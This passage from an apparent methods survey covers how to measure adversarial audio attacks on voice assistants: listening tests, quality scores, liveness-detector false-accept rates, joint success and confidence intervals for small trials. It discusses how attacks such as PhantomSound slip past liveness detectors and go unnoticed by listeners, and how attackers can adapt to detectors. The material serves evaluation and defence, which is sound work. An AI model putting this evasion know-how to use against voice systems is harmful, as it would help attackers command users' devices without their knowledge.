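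The fall with distance is believable, since sound gets weaker as it spreads, but the percentages are less reliable. Only two of the 20 participants took part in person, and the other 18 played the sounds on their own equipment. Their volume settings must have varied, so the sound may have been louder for one person at 2 metres than for another at 50 centimetres. People who press "play" themselves also know that a sound is coming, and some played the perturbations several times before answering. A real victim would have no warning and could not replay the sound.

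Some participants said they understood the perturbations, which were meaningless syllables, so a tester should ask people to write down what they heard instead of accepting "yes, I understood it". Guo and colleagues checked for inconsistent answers, such as hearing a sound from far away but not from nearby. However, a participant who answered "heard it" every time would pass that check. Including silent trials, with no perturbation, would reveal this.

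### Automatic quality measures

Listening tests are slow, so many researchers use software that predicts how listeners would rate the audio. The best known is PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), developed around 2001 to test telephone networks. It aligns a clean recording with a degraded one, converts both into a rough model of loudness across time and pitch, and turns the differences into a score from about −0.5 to 4.5. Abdullah and colleagues object that such telephone measures respond to faults like jitter, lost packets and white noise, which existing attacks don't aim to produce. PESQ's successor, POLQA (Perceptual Objective Listening Quality Analysis), covers a wider range of frequencies and handles the timing changes of internet calls better. It still rates the overall quality of a call, so a short, odd syllable in an otherwise clean recording may hardly lower the score.

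STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) is designed to predict how well people understand noisy speech, especially after noise-reduction software has processed it. It measures how closely the rise and fall of energy in each frequency band matches the clean recording, and gives a score that normally lies between 0 and 1. A high score means that people can probably still understand the original words, but they might also hear a second voice quite clearly.

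Nafez and colleagues measured PESQ and STOI on about four hours of Polish speech with perturbations at an SNR of 27 decibels. STOI averaged 0.97 and PESQ averaged 3.0, so the words remained almost fully intelligible but the quality was only fair to good. They attribute the lower PESQ score to a faint, steady hiss in the pauses between words, which they acknowledge people may hear. PESQ is probably more trustworthy here than it would be for a hidden command, because telephone engineers designed it with faults like steady noise in mind. But no listeners took part, so we can't tell from the scores how many people would notice the hiss or think it strange.

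PESQ, POLQA and STOI all need the clean recording for comparison. Other software uses a neural network trained on people's ratings to predict an opinion score from a single recording. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* uses three such predictors: DNSMOS, built to evaluate noise-removal software; NISQA, for the quality of transmitted speech; and UTMOS, for synthetic speech.

| Predictor | Clean speech | After the attack | Change |
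|---|---|---|---|
| DNSMOS | 3.07 | 2.95 | −0.12 |
| NISQA | 3.71 | 3.53 | −0.18 |
| UTMOS | 3.76 | 3.59 | −0.17 |

The changes are small, but the scores are hard to interpret without the clean baseline. A reader who didn't know that 3.07 was the score for the unaltered speech would think it mediocre on a five-point scale.

To compare attacks fairly, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* rejects settings that average below 2.5 on any of the three predictors, then picks the strongest remaining settings for each attack. This is more sensible than forcing very different attacks to have the same L2 norm. The limit is uneven, though, because it allows a drop from clean speech of 0.57 points on DNSMOS but 1.26 on UTMOS.

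A predictor that doesn't use the original recording also can't detect whether the words have changed, so a fluent sentence with the wrong words could score as well as the right one. Because these predictors are neural networks, an attacker who optimises a recording against one of them might raise the recording's score without making it sound better.

### Speech rebuilt from features

The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* rebuilds the whole recording with a vocoder, which makes waveform distances nearly useless because two waveforms can sound the same and still be far apart. For example, flipping the sign of every sample in a recording normally leaves it sounding identical. But the difference between the two versions has twice the amplitude of the original and four times its energy, so the SNR is −6 decibels.

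More generally, suppose the original x and the rebuilt recording z have the same energy, and let c be the correlation between their samples:

c = (x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + … + xₙzₙ) / ‖x‖₂²

Expanding the squares in ‖z − x‖₂² gives 2(1 − c) × ‖x‖₂², so

SNR = −10 × log₁₀(2(1 − c))

| Correlation between the waveforms | SNR |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 17 dB |
| 0.9 | 7 dB |
| 0 | −3 dB |
| −1 (reversed polarity) | −6 dB |

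A vocoder is designed to reproduce the strength of each frequency at each moment, but it may shift the waves in time by a fraction of a cycle. People barely notice these small shifts, but the shifts can bring the correlation between the original and rebuilt waveforms close to zero. The rebuilt speech would then have an SNR of about −3 decibels, worse than any of the Occam examples in Zheng and colleagues' listening test, and might still sound natural. Scale-invariant SNR corrects for reversed polarity but not for these shifts, because it only scales the whole recording by a single factor.

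Comparing spectrograms avoids much of this problem. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports a correlation of 0.97 between the spectrograms of the clean and attacked speech for one example. However, the correlation might stay high even if the attack added a short sound that people would find strange.

Ten volunteers each heard 100 pairs of clean and attacked recordings and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. They then heard 100 attacked recordings without the clean versions and noticed no significant distortion in 92% of them. When they transcribed what they heard, their word error rate was 5.47%, compared with 75.43% for the small version of Whisper on attacked speech.

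The transcription test matters most for this kind of attack because, if the vocoder had changed the words people hear, the recogniser might have been right to transcribe something else. The volunteers' error rate of 5.47% largely rules that out, though their error rate on clean speech would have been a useful comparison.

The result for pairs is less certain, because *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports no pairs of identical recordings. If listeners said "different" for 10% of identical pairs, the formula used for Occam would lower the share of pairs in which they really heard a difference from 14% to about 4%. The 14% could also be too low, because a listener who was bored by the fiftieth pair might have answered "same" out of habit.

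Another useful control would be clean speech that has gone through the vocoder with no perturbation. If people noticed distortion in it as often as in the attacked speech, the vocoder would be the cause. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* includes a similar control for the recogniser. When its program ran without the part that pushes the transcript away from the correct words, the word error rate was only 6.6%, so the vocoder alone does little harm to recognition.

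Wilbrand Peña and colleagues' attack generates speech from text, so testers have no original audio to compare it with. They can only ask listeners what the speaker said and whether the voice sounded human.

### Running a sound listening test

A good test mixes several kinds of trial in random order, without telling the listener which is which.

| What the listener hears | What the tester learns |
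|---|---|
| The clean recording, then the attacked one | How often people notice a difference |
| The clean recording twice | How often people report a difference that isn't there |
| The clean recording, then one with an obvious added voice | Whether the listener is paying attention and the equipment works |
| The attacked recording alone | Whether it seems suspicious without a comparison |
| The clean recording alone | How often ordinary recordings seem suspicious |

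The trials with two identical recordings or an obvious added voice are catch trials, because the tester knows the right answer. The tester should decide before the test how many errors on these trials will disqualify a listener. Otherwise, the tester would be tempted to drop people who gave inconvenient answers.

The questions should distinguish between hearing a sound, finding it odd and understanding it. In Guo and colleagues' study, the answer for hearing a sound combined hearing it with taking it for normal noise, and Zheng and colleagues did not ask separately whether the sound was odd. It is better to ask first whether the listener heard anything besides the main voice or music, then whether it seemed out of place, and finally what it said, with a blank space for the answer.

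The most important answer depends on the attack. PhantomSound's syllables have no meaning, so a low rate of understanding proves little, and the tester should look at how many people found them odd. ALIF disguises a command as unintelligible noise, so the main concern is whether people understand the command. For an untargeted attack that aims to leave speech sounding normal, the tester should also check that people still understand the original words.

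Each listener should hear a given command only once, at one SNR, so that hearing an easy version doesn't help them recognize a harder one. The tester should also report who the listeners were. Abdullah and colleagues complain that existing studies don't cover all the factors that affect what people understand, such as age, first language, hearing range, equipment and background noise. Zheng and colleagues' 37 listeners, for instance, were all aged 19 to 24. Older people tend to hear high frequencies less well, so they might miss a hiss that this group would notice.

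Even a careful test of this kind measures what people notice when they are listening for something. To find out what an unsuspecting user would notice, a tester could ask people to carry out ordinary tasks with a voice assistant, play the attack during one of them, and ask about it only afterwards. This requires many participants, because each person can be surprised only once.

### From headphones to a room

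How loud an audio file sounds depends on how it is played, so testers should measure the playback level at the listener's position in decibels of sound pressure level (dB SPL). On this scale, 0 is about the quietest sound a young person with good hearing can detect. dB SPL describes the physical strength of a single sound, unlike SNR, which compares the strength of two sounds.

In their attack tests, Guo and colleagues played the perturbation at 60 dB SPL, with background noise of 39.8 dB in an apartment, 41.2 dB in a laboratory and 58 dB outdoors. In the apartment, the perturbation was about 20 dB above the noise, which helps explain why people could hear similar sounds from nearby. Outdoors it was 2 dB above the noise. Guo and colleagues advise attackers to play it louder there and argue that it would still be hard to notice.

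Headphones can make an attack seem easier to hear than it would be in a room. Suppose a loudspeaker 15 centimetres from a voice assistant plays a song with a hidden command, and the song reaches the device at 70 dB SPL and the command at 60. In open space, both would be 20 decibels weaker at 1.5 metres. The song would reach a person sitting there at 50 dB SPL and the command at 40, which is about the level of the background noise in Guo and colleagues' apartment. The SNR is 10 decibels in both places, but the room noise may hide the command from the person and not from the device. Someone who heard the same file on headphones, at 70 dB SPL and in silence, would be much more likely to notice the command. In a real room, echoes would make the 20-decibel drop smaller.

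For PhantomSound, headphones could have the opposite effect. If a tester mixes the voice and the perturbation into one file, both seem to come from the same place. In a room, the voice comes from the user and the perturbation from a hidden loudspeaker, which helps a bystander tell them apart. The user's own voice is very loud in their ears and may cover the perturbation, but it covers much less for someone sitting next to the loudspeaker. A test should therefore include both people who speak the command and people who only listen.

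The listeners should also hear the attack at the volume and distance at which it fools the device. Guo and colleagues found that PhantomSound succeeds more often when it is louder, but most of the people in their listening study chose their own volume. Some of the sounds that listeners didn't notice may have been too quiet to change a transcript.

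## Measuring how often a liveness detector lets the attack through

An attack can fool the recogniser without the user noticing and still fail because a liveness detector rejects the recording. The false-accept rate depends on how strict the detector is and on what else the microphone picked up, so a rate of 95% could come from a dangerous attack or from a detector that accepts nearly everything.

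### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors reduce a recording to a single score. Void, by Ahmed and colleagues, adds up the power at each frequency over the whole recording and derives most of its 97 features from the result. In one example, about 70% of the power in a live voice was below 1,000 hertz, whereas a phone's loudspeaker spread the same share up to about 4,000 hertz. A classifier trained on live and replayed speech then uses the features to classify the recording as one or the other.

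Under the rules in *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), the plan for one of a series of public contests between detectors, a high score means genuine speech. With that convention, a detector with threshold θ accepts a recording as live if its score s is at least θ. The false-accept rate (FAR) and false-reject rate (FRR) are then

FAR(θ) = (attack recordings with s ≥ θ) / (all attack recordings)

FRR(θ) = (live recordings with s < θ) / (all live recordings)

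Suppose a detector gives ten live recordings and ten attack recordings these invented scores:

- Live: 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.73, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47, 0.35
- Attack: 0.81, 0.69, 0.55, 0.44, 0.38, 0.31, 0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.06

| Threshold θ | Attacks accepted (FAR) | Live recordings rejected (FRR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.57 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 10% | 40% |
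| 0.82 | 0% | 60% |

Every row uses the same recordings and scores, yet an attacker could truthfully report that 60% of the attacks got through and the detector's developer that none did. A false-accept rate therefore means little without the false-reject rate at the same threshold. A detector that accepted 95% of recordings at random would have a false-accept rate of 95% and a false-reject rate of 5%. The two rates add up to 100% for any detector that guesses, and their sum must be well below that for a detector to be useful.

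The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. Here it is 20%. Researchers can use it to compare detectors without agreeing on a threshold, but few companies would want to run a detector at the EER threshold. *t-DCF* (2018), which proposes a cost-based measure instead, notes that the EER is poorly suited to telephone banking because nearly all callers are genuine.

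Speech engineers at a large company told Ahmed and colleagues that a usable detector needs an equal error rate of about 10% or less. At exactly 10%, an assistant that heard 1,000 live commands for every attack would reject 100 of those commands and let the attack through one time in ten. A company might well choose a more lenient threshold to avoid annoying its customers, which would raise the false-accept rate above the equal error rate.

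### Different names for the same errors

The current international standard for testing such detectors is ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). Its name for the false-accept rate is the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), and for the false-reject rate, the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). A "presentation" is whatever a person or a loudspeaker puts in front of the sensor.

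APCER is narrower than an ordinary false-accept rate because testers must calculate it separately for each "species" of attack, meaning attacks made in the same way. ISO/IEC gives an example with ten species. One system detects 90% of all attacks but misses every attack of the tenth species, while another detects 85% of each species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth species can evade detection every time. The standard therefore also defines a rate based only on the most successful species for a given level of attacker skill and resources.

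The standard has a separate rate for attacks that get no response. Suppose a tester plays 20 attacks, five are too faint to wake the assistant, and the detector accepts six of the rest. The false-accept rate is 30% of all the attacks played but 40% of the 15 that reached the detector.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth contest in the series. The contest uses "miss" for a genuine recording that the detector rejects and "false alarm" for a fake one that it accepts. Readers who think of a detector as an alarm would probably expect the opposite.

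*QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, calls an attack a "positive", so a false negative is an attack that the liveness detector accepts as live.

| Source | Attack accepted as live | Live speech rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | False accept | No rate given |
| Ahmed and colleagues | False acceptance | False rejection |
| ISO/IEC | APCER | BPCER |
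| Wang and colleagues | False alarm | Miss |
| Chen and colleagues | False negative | False positive |

ASVspoof 5 ranks detectors by a cost that combines the two errors. In the notation used here, it is

cost(θ) = β × FRR(θ) + FAR(θ)

where β depends on how common attacks are and how much each error matters. The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as costly as rejecting a genuine recording, so β = (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9. In the invented example, the cost is 0.58 at the equal-error threshold and 0.49 at the more lenient threshold of 0.45. Accepting everything costs 1, so a detector with a cost near 1 is hardly worth having.

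The contest's main measure is the lowest detection cost across all thresholds, which testers can find only after seeing the correct labels. Wang and colleagues also report the cost at a threshold fixed in advance. This second figure is closer to what an attacker faces, because the operator of a real detector must choose the threshold before the attack.

### A live voice or the right voice

"False accept" can also mean that a speaker verifier has mistaken a stranger for the enrolled user. Chen and colleagues use false-accept rate (FAR) in that sense in an appendix, but they report their liveness results as false negatives.

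Some researchers combine two mistakes, accepting strangers and accepting fakes, in one figure. *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026), a study of verifiers designed to resist fake speech, reports an equal error rate that treats strangers' live voices and fake recordings as a single class to reject. This can hide a serious weakness against fakes. If a system accepts 9 of 900 strangers (1%) and 50 of 100 fakes (50%), its combined false-accept rate is only 5.9%.

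*a-DCF* (2024) argues against using this combined equal error rate to compare systems and proposes a cost with a separate term for each type of mistake. ASVspoof 5 adopted it for combined systems, with weights of about 0.84 for accepted fakes and 0.16 for accepted strangers. The system in the example would score about 0.42 out of 1 on that part of the cost. *ELEAT-SAGA* also reports this cost.

### PhantomSound's liveness test

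Guo and colleagues rebuilt the CQCC-GMM, STC and Void detectors for their test. CQCC-GMM, the baseline in the 2017 ASVspoof contest on replayed speech, compares a recording's frequency features with statistical models of natural and replayed voices. STC is a neural network from the team that won the contest.

For the contest's own recordings, Ahmed and colleagues list equal error rates of 23.0% for CQCC-GMM, 11.6% for Void and 7.4% for a network of the winning type. When they built that network themselves, with settings from its developers, they got 12.7%, so a rebuilt detector can be noticeably worse than the original.

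Guo and colleagues played 20 perturbations while a user spoke the command and recorded each result on a smartphone. Each detector accepted 19 or 20 of the 20 recordings as live (95% to 100%), but the sample is too small to show whether one detector did better than another. The same test included 20 examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method and ten from the Devil's Whisper website, all played entirely through a loudspeaker. Void accepted fewer than 15% of these, and the two older detectors accepted about 40%.

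PhantomSound has an advantage because every one of its recordings contains a real person speaking, who supplies most of the sound. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 12 decibels, as in the earlier one-second example, the perturbation accounts for about 6% of the total energy. Void adds up power over the whole recording, so a short, quiet sound from a loudspeaker probably changes its features very little. The detector correctly identifies a live speaker, but that doesn't establish whether someone else is adding to the command.

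The attack still gets past these detectors, which is a problem for anyone relying on them. But the result does not show that the perturbation itself resembles live speech. A radio playing quietly behind the user might pass just as often, and many users would want it to, because people give commands with the television on.

Guo and colleagues report no thresholds, false-reject rates, or results for the user's speech without the perturbation. But Void rejected more than 85% of the loudspeaker attacks, so its threshold can't have been so lenient that it accepted everything. The evidence is weaker for the older detectors, which accepted about 40% of these attacks.

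Three more kinds of recording would have made the test much easier to interpret. Recordings of the user speaking alone would give the false-reject rate. Recordings of the user speaking over a harmless sound of the same length and loudness would show whether the detectors ignore any quiet sound from a loudspeaker. Recordings of the perturbation alone would show whether it can pass as live without the user's speech.

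The comparison with the other attacks is also uneven, because the delivery method differs as well as the attack. PhantomSound has a variant in which the loudspeaker plays the complete adversarial example, which the detectors would probably have rejected more often. That variant also has a higher success rate on devices than the one that produced the 95% to 100% false-accept rate.

Ahmed and colleagues report a very different result for recordings that combine replayed commands with live voices. Void detected 98.2% of them, a false-accept rate of 1.8%. A replayed command is probably longer and louder than one of PhantomSound's syllables, and so easier to detect. The two copies of Void may also have had different training data or thresholds. Testing one copy with sounds of increasing length and loudness, played over the same live voice, would show how long and loud a sound must be for Void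 to detect it.

A detector could also try to judge the parts of a recording separately. *MixedTruth* (2026) does this for a related problem, synthetic speech and synthetic background sound. A detector could also use several microphones, since the user's voice and a hidden loudspeaker usually reach them from different directions. Guo and colleagues left out detectors that they said needed extra hardware, including the one that Meng, Li and colleagues designed for smart speakers (*Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, 2025, first published in 2022). Many smart speakers already have several microphones, so the test results apply more to a phone with one recording channel than to the best available defence.

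### The same attack as a file and through a loudspeaker

QFA2SR, Chen and colleagues' attack, makes one person's voice pass as another's without querying the target beforehand. Their liveness test is easier to interpret than PhantomSound's because it includes live voices and tests audio files separately from playback. They used Void and two detectors from the ASVspoof contests, LFCC-LCNN (a neural network) and LFCC-GMM (a statistical model), all trained on the contests' replayed speech. They averaged the playback results over nine set-ups, each pairing one of three loudspeakers with one of three recording devices.

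| Detector | Live voices rejected | Attacks accepted, played through a loudspeaker | Attacks accepted, sent as files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void | 20.9% | 19.8% | 89.0% |
| LFCC-LCNN | 40.8% | 40.7% | 84.5% |
| LFCC-GMM | 38.2% | 38.4% | 75.0% |

Each detector rejects live voices at nearly the same rate as it accepts played attacks, so the thresholds were at or near the equal-error point for these recordings. Real users would not tolerate these thresholds, because even Void would reject one live command in five. For each of the two LFCC detectors, the two error rates add up to about 80%, not far below the 100% that guessing would give.

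The detectors accepted most of the attacks sent as files because they look for traces of a loudspeaker, and these files had never been played through one. Void even accepted the files more often than it accepted live voices (89% against 79%). A high false-accept rate is almost inevitable in such a test, so it is weak evidence of how well the attack hides. A detector of replayed speech is therefore the wrong defence for a service that accepts uploaded audio. The international ISO/IEC standard is similarly limited to attacks at the capture device, such as a microphone.

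If the copy of Void that Guo and colleagues used to test PhantomSound had rejected live speech as often as this one did, about 16 of 20 clean commands would have passed, fewer than the 19 or 20 that passed with a perturbation added. It is hard to see why a perturbation would make a live voice seem more live, so their threshold was probably more lenient or their recordings easier to recognise as live. Without a test on clean speech, we can't tell which.

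### Newer detectors and unfamiliar recordings

Detectors have improved greatly since these tests, at least on files of synthetic speech. The ASVspoof 5 data includes cloned voices from recent speech generators, and some of the attacks add adversarial filters. The Malafide filter makes fake speech harder to detect, while Malacopula makes it more likely to pass as the target speaker. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's account of its own detector, reports an equal error rate of 0.14% on this data. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the fakes for 15 of the 16 attacks, including those with the filters.

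Results still vary widely with the data and the attack. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an equal error rate of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5 and 0.03% on SpoofCeleb, another collection of fake speech. Within ASVspoof 5, the rate ranged from 0.48% for one voice-cloning system to 7.74% for another. An attacker with access to both systems would use the one with the higher error rate, as in the standard's example of the tenth species.

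*How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) tested detectors on speech from generators built around neural codecs, which are networks that compress audio. Detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 did not generalize well to this speech. Even after training on the new data, two detectors had equal error rates of about 20% on the full test set. Phone and internet services can also use neural codecs to transmit genuine speech, so a detector that learns to reject traces of a codec may reject live users.

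False rejects can be the main problem even when a detector catches nearly every attack, so reporting only the false-accept rate can hide a detector's main weakness. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025), a detector with near-perfect accuracy on all the ASVspoof 5 attacks still did much worse on that test set than on other data, because it classified authentic recordings as fake. The paper attributes these errors to heavy compression of the authentic speech, although Wang and colleagues say the organisers compressed the fake speech too.

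None of these results shows how the newer detectors would handle PhantomSound or a replayed command. ASVspoof 5 assumes that the attacker posts an audio file online or feeds it directly into a phone line, so the audio is never played through a loudspeaker into a microphone.

Replayed speech is still hard to detect when the equipment or room is unfamiliar. Meng and colleagues describe lost accuracy in changing environments as a known problem for detectors that rely on audio alone. Void fits this description, with an equal error rate of 0.3% on its developers' own recordings, 11.6% on the 2017 contest data and about 20% in Chen and colleagues' test. For the 0.3% figure, the developers split their recordings at random into training and test sets, so the same loudspeakers probably appeared in both. To learn how a detector will perform in an unfamiliar home, a tester should keep some loudspeakers,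 microphones and rooms out of the training data.

Attackers can also adapt to a detector. *FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that looks for adversarial examples instead of loudspeakers. It distorts a recording in several ways and checks whether the speaker recogniser keeps giving similar answers, because adversarial perturbations tend to stop working when the sound changes. Its accuracy on adversarial examples was 98.7%, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary speech by 6.1%. Against an attacker who knew how it worked, the detector's accuracy fell to 84% in the worst case.

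Kamel and colleagues warn that attackers can get around existing detectors of fake speech by designing the attack with the detector in mind. Neither PhantomSound nor QFA2SR tried this, so an attacker who did could get higher false-accept rates than they report. ISO/IEC says a rate above zero proves only that this kind of attack can succeed, since another tester might get a higher or lower figure.

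### Joint success

An attacker facing a liveness detector needs the recogniser to make the intended error and the detector to accept the recording, both on the same attempt. The joint success rate is

J = (trials that fool the recogniser and pass the detector) / (all trials)

Published papers usually give the two rates separately. If S is the success rate and F the false-accept rate on the same set of trials, then J must lie between these limits:

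max(0, S + F − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(S, F)

In 20 trials, PhantomSound's rates of 45% on devices and 95% on detectors would correspond to 9 attacks that fool the recogniser and 19 that pass the detector. If the one attack the detector rejects is among those 9, then 8 attacks (40%) do both; otherwise all 9 (45%) do.

In Guo and colleagues' comparison, Devil's Whisper worked with nine of ten commands on Google Home, and the older detectors accepted about 40% of its recordings. At those rates, nine of ten trials would fool the recogniser and four would pass the detector. At least three of those four would also fool the recogniser, so the attack would do both in 30% to 40% of trials.

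| Attack and detector | S | F | Limits on J | J if the outcomes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomSound, any of the three | 45% | 95% | 40% to 45% | 43% |
| Devil's Whisper, older detectors | 90% | 40% | 30% to 40% | 36% |
| Devil's Whisper, Void | 90% | 15% | 5% to 15% | 14% |

The last row uses 15%, the upper end of what Guo and colleagues report for Void. On these figures PhantomSound has the higher joint success, although its attack success rate is half as high. But its 45% is for untargeted attacks, while the 90% for Devil's Whisper is for targeted ones, which are harder. PhantomSound's targeted rate on devices is lower than 45%. If it were 30%, joint success would be between 25% and 30%, below the range for Devil's Whisper with the older detectors but above its range with Void.

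The limits also assume that both rates describe the same trials, but the success rates come from audio played to voice-controlled devices and the false-accept rates come from recordings on a smartphone. Guo and colleagues don't say how many of the 20 recordings in the liveness test would have changed a transcript. The figures in the table are therefore rough estimates of what a joint test might find.

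The limits on joint success are often too wide to be useful. Chen and colleagues' attack impersonated the target speaker on Google Assistant in 60% of attempts, and Void accepted 19.8% of the attack recordings played through a loudspeaker. The joint success rate could be anywhere from zero to 19.8%.

Multiplying the two rates, as in the last column of the table, assumes that fooling the recogniser and passing the detector are independent, which they often won't be. If PhantomSound's perturbation barely reaches the microphone, the detector receives an ordinary live voice and accepts it, while the recogniser transcribes the original command correctly. A louder perturbation is more likely to change the transcript but also more likely to reveal the loudspeaker. Joint success would then be lower than the product. With an attack like Devil's Whisper, a better loudspeaker could make joint success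 higher than the product, because it might make the command easier to recognise and leave fewer traces for the detector.

For speaker verification, the international standard has a joint measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). It is the share of attacks that the complete system accepts, after both the voice comparison and the liveness check. The 2023 edition also introduced a relative version, which adds the system's false-reject rate at the same threshold to the IAPAR. A system that rejects everyone scores badly on this version because its false-reject rate is 100%.

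Tests on commercial assistants may already measure joint success without the tester knowing. If a device runs a hidden liveness check and ignores commands that fail it, the measured success rate already reflects that check. Multiplying this rate by another detector's false-accept rate would then give the success rate for a device with two liveness checks.

When testers control both systems, they can send each microphone recording to the recogniser and the detector and keep the two results together. They should also run clean live commands from the same room and microphone through the detector. If the testers save the detector's scores and threshold with the transcripts, other researchers can recalculate joint success at a stricter threshold.

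## Choosing how many trials to run and stating the uncertainty

An attack that works in 10 of 10 trials has a 100% success rate in that test, but most readers want to know how often it would work in further trials. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the measured success rate as an estimate of the rate across all attacks of the same kind. Many of the over-the-air and liveness tests described earlier had only 10 to 25 trials, so their estimates are rough.

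### Intervals for small counts

A confidence interval shows how rough an estimate is. If a tester repeated the whole test many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The usual formula for a success rate p̂ measured in n trials is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The normal-approximation 95% interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when the measured rate p is near 0 or 100%. With 10 successes in 10 trials, the term under the root is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and wrongly shows no uncertainty. With 19 successes in 20 trials, it runs from 85% to 105%.

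Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the usual formula for confidence intervals on tests of language models, which often have thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reply that many tests are much smaller. In their simulations with 100 trials, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer trials.

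The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval contains the true rates that could plausibly have produced the result. Its lower end is the rate at which a result at least this good would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a result no better than this would occur 2.5% of the time. An attack with true rate p succeeds n times in a row with probability pⁿ, so if all n trials succeed, the lower end is 0.025^(1/n). For ten trials that is 69%.

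The Wilson method gives an approximate interval that never extends beyond 0 or 100%:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Result | Usual formula | Exact | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 69% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 75% to 99.9% | 76% to 99% |
| 19 of 25 | 59% to 93% | 55% to 91% | 57% to 89% |

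Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. For counts like these, the choice makes little difference.

PhantomSound's false-accept rate of 95% to 100% comes from 20 recordings per detector, so the true rate could be about 75%. NI-Occam, an attack by Zheng and colleagues that sends no queries, worked with four to six of ten examples, depending on the voice assistant. The exact confidence intervals are 12% to 74% for four of ten and 26% to 88% for six of ten, so ten examples are too few to tell which assistant is easier to attack.

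### Comparing two attacks

Guo and colleagues compare PhantomSound with Devil's Whisper on Google's transcription service, where Devil's Whisper succeeded in 10 of 10 trials and PhantomSound in 19 of 25. The difference of 24 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce this difference. All six failures in the 35 trials were among PhantomSound's 25. If the two attacks were equally good, the probability of this would be 11%. Adding the outcomes in the other direction that are at least as unlikely gives a two-sided p-value of 0.15. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so there were too few trials to show whether one attack is better.

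The same table covers eight services and devices. PhantomSound had a higher success rate than Devil's Whisper on Amazon's transcription service (20 of 25 against 4 of 10, p = 0.04), but a lower one on Google Assistant (12 of 25 against 10 of 10, p = 0.005). With eight comparisons, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 34% even if the attacks were equally good everywhere, assuming the comparisons were independent. A simple correction is to divide 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.006. Only the Google Assistant result is below it. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, computes intervals, significance tests and corrected comparisons from a table of individual results.

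It is better to work out the number of trials before starting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the 0.05 level, each attack needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True rates | Trials per attack |
|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 29 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 |
| 95% and 85% | 138 |
| 95% and 90% | 432 |

Distinguishing a 95% success rate from an 85% one takes about 140 trials per attack, and somewhat more with Fisher's test, which is cautious. With 20 trials per attack, Fisher's test would detect that difference only about 7% of the time.

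Detecting a large difference takes far fewer trials. The Void detector accepted at least 19 of 20 PhantomSound recordings and at most one of ten from Devil's Whisper, which gives a p-value below 0.0001. These small samples are enough to show that the acceptance rates differ, but not to estimate either rate precisely.

Testers can also save trials by running both attacks on the same carriers and targets. Some carriers are hard for any attack, so Miller recommends analysing the difference between the attacks on each item, which cancels out this shared difficulty. If the two attacks' results have a correlation of 0.3, distinguishing a 95% success rate from an 85% one takes about 100 carriers instead of 140.

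### Five examples played five times each

These calculations assume independent trials, but PhantomSound's 25 trials per service were five examples played five times each. A badly made example will probably fail on most of its plays, so a fifth play adds much less information than a new example would.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes between performance on a fixed set of test items and performance on the wider population of similar items. Playing PhantomSound's five examples repeatedly gives a precise estimate of how well those five work, but the sample size for predicting how well its next example will work is still five.

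Guo and colleagues report only the total for each service. Hypothetically, a total of 19 of 25 could come from five examples that succeed 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3 times, or from five that succeed 5, 5, 5, 4 and 0 times. The usual formula gives the same interval in both cases, even though the first suggests that every example works about three-quarters of the time and the second suggests that most examples nearly always work and some never do.

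A clustered standard error takes the grouping into account. If k₁, k₂ and so on are the numbers of successes for each example, and m is the number of plays per example, then

SE = (1/n) × √((k₁ − m × p̂)² + (k₂ − m × p̂)² + …)

For the second case this gives 17 percentage points, compared with 8.5 if the plays were independent. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

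Another way to compute an interval is the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the test by drawing new samples from the results. To resample by example, a tester would

1. draw five examples at random from the five, so that some may appear twice and others not at all;
2. keep all five plays of every example drawn, and compute the success rate;
3. repeat this several thousand times;
4. take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

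For the second invented case, this gives an interval of 36% to 100%. Drawing individual plays instead would give 60% to 92%, which is much too narrow.

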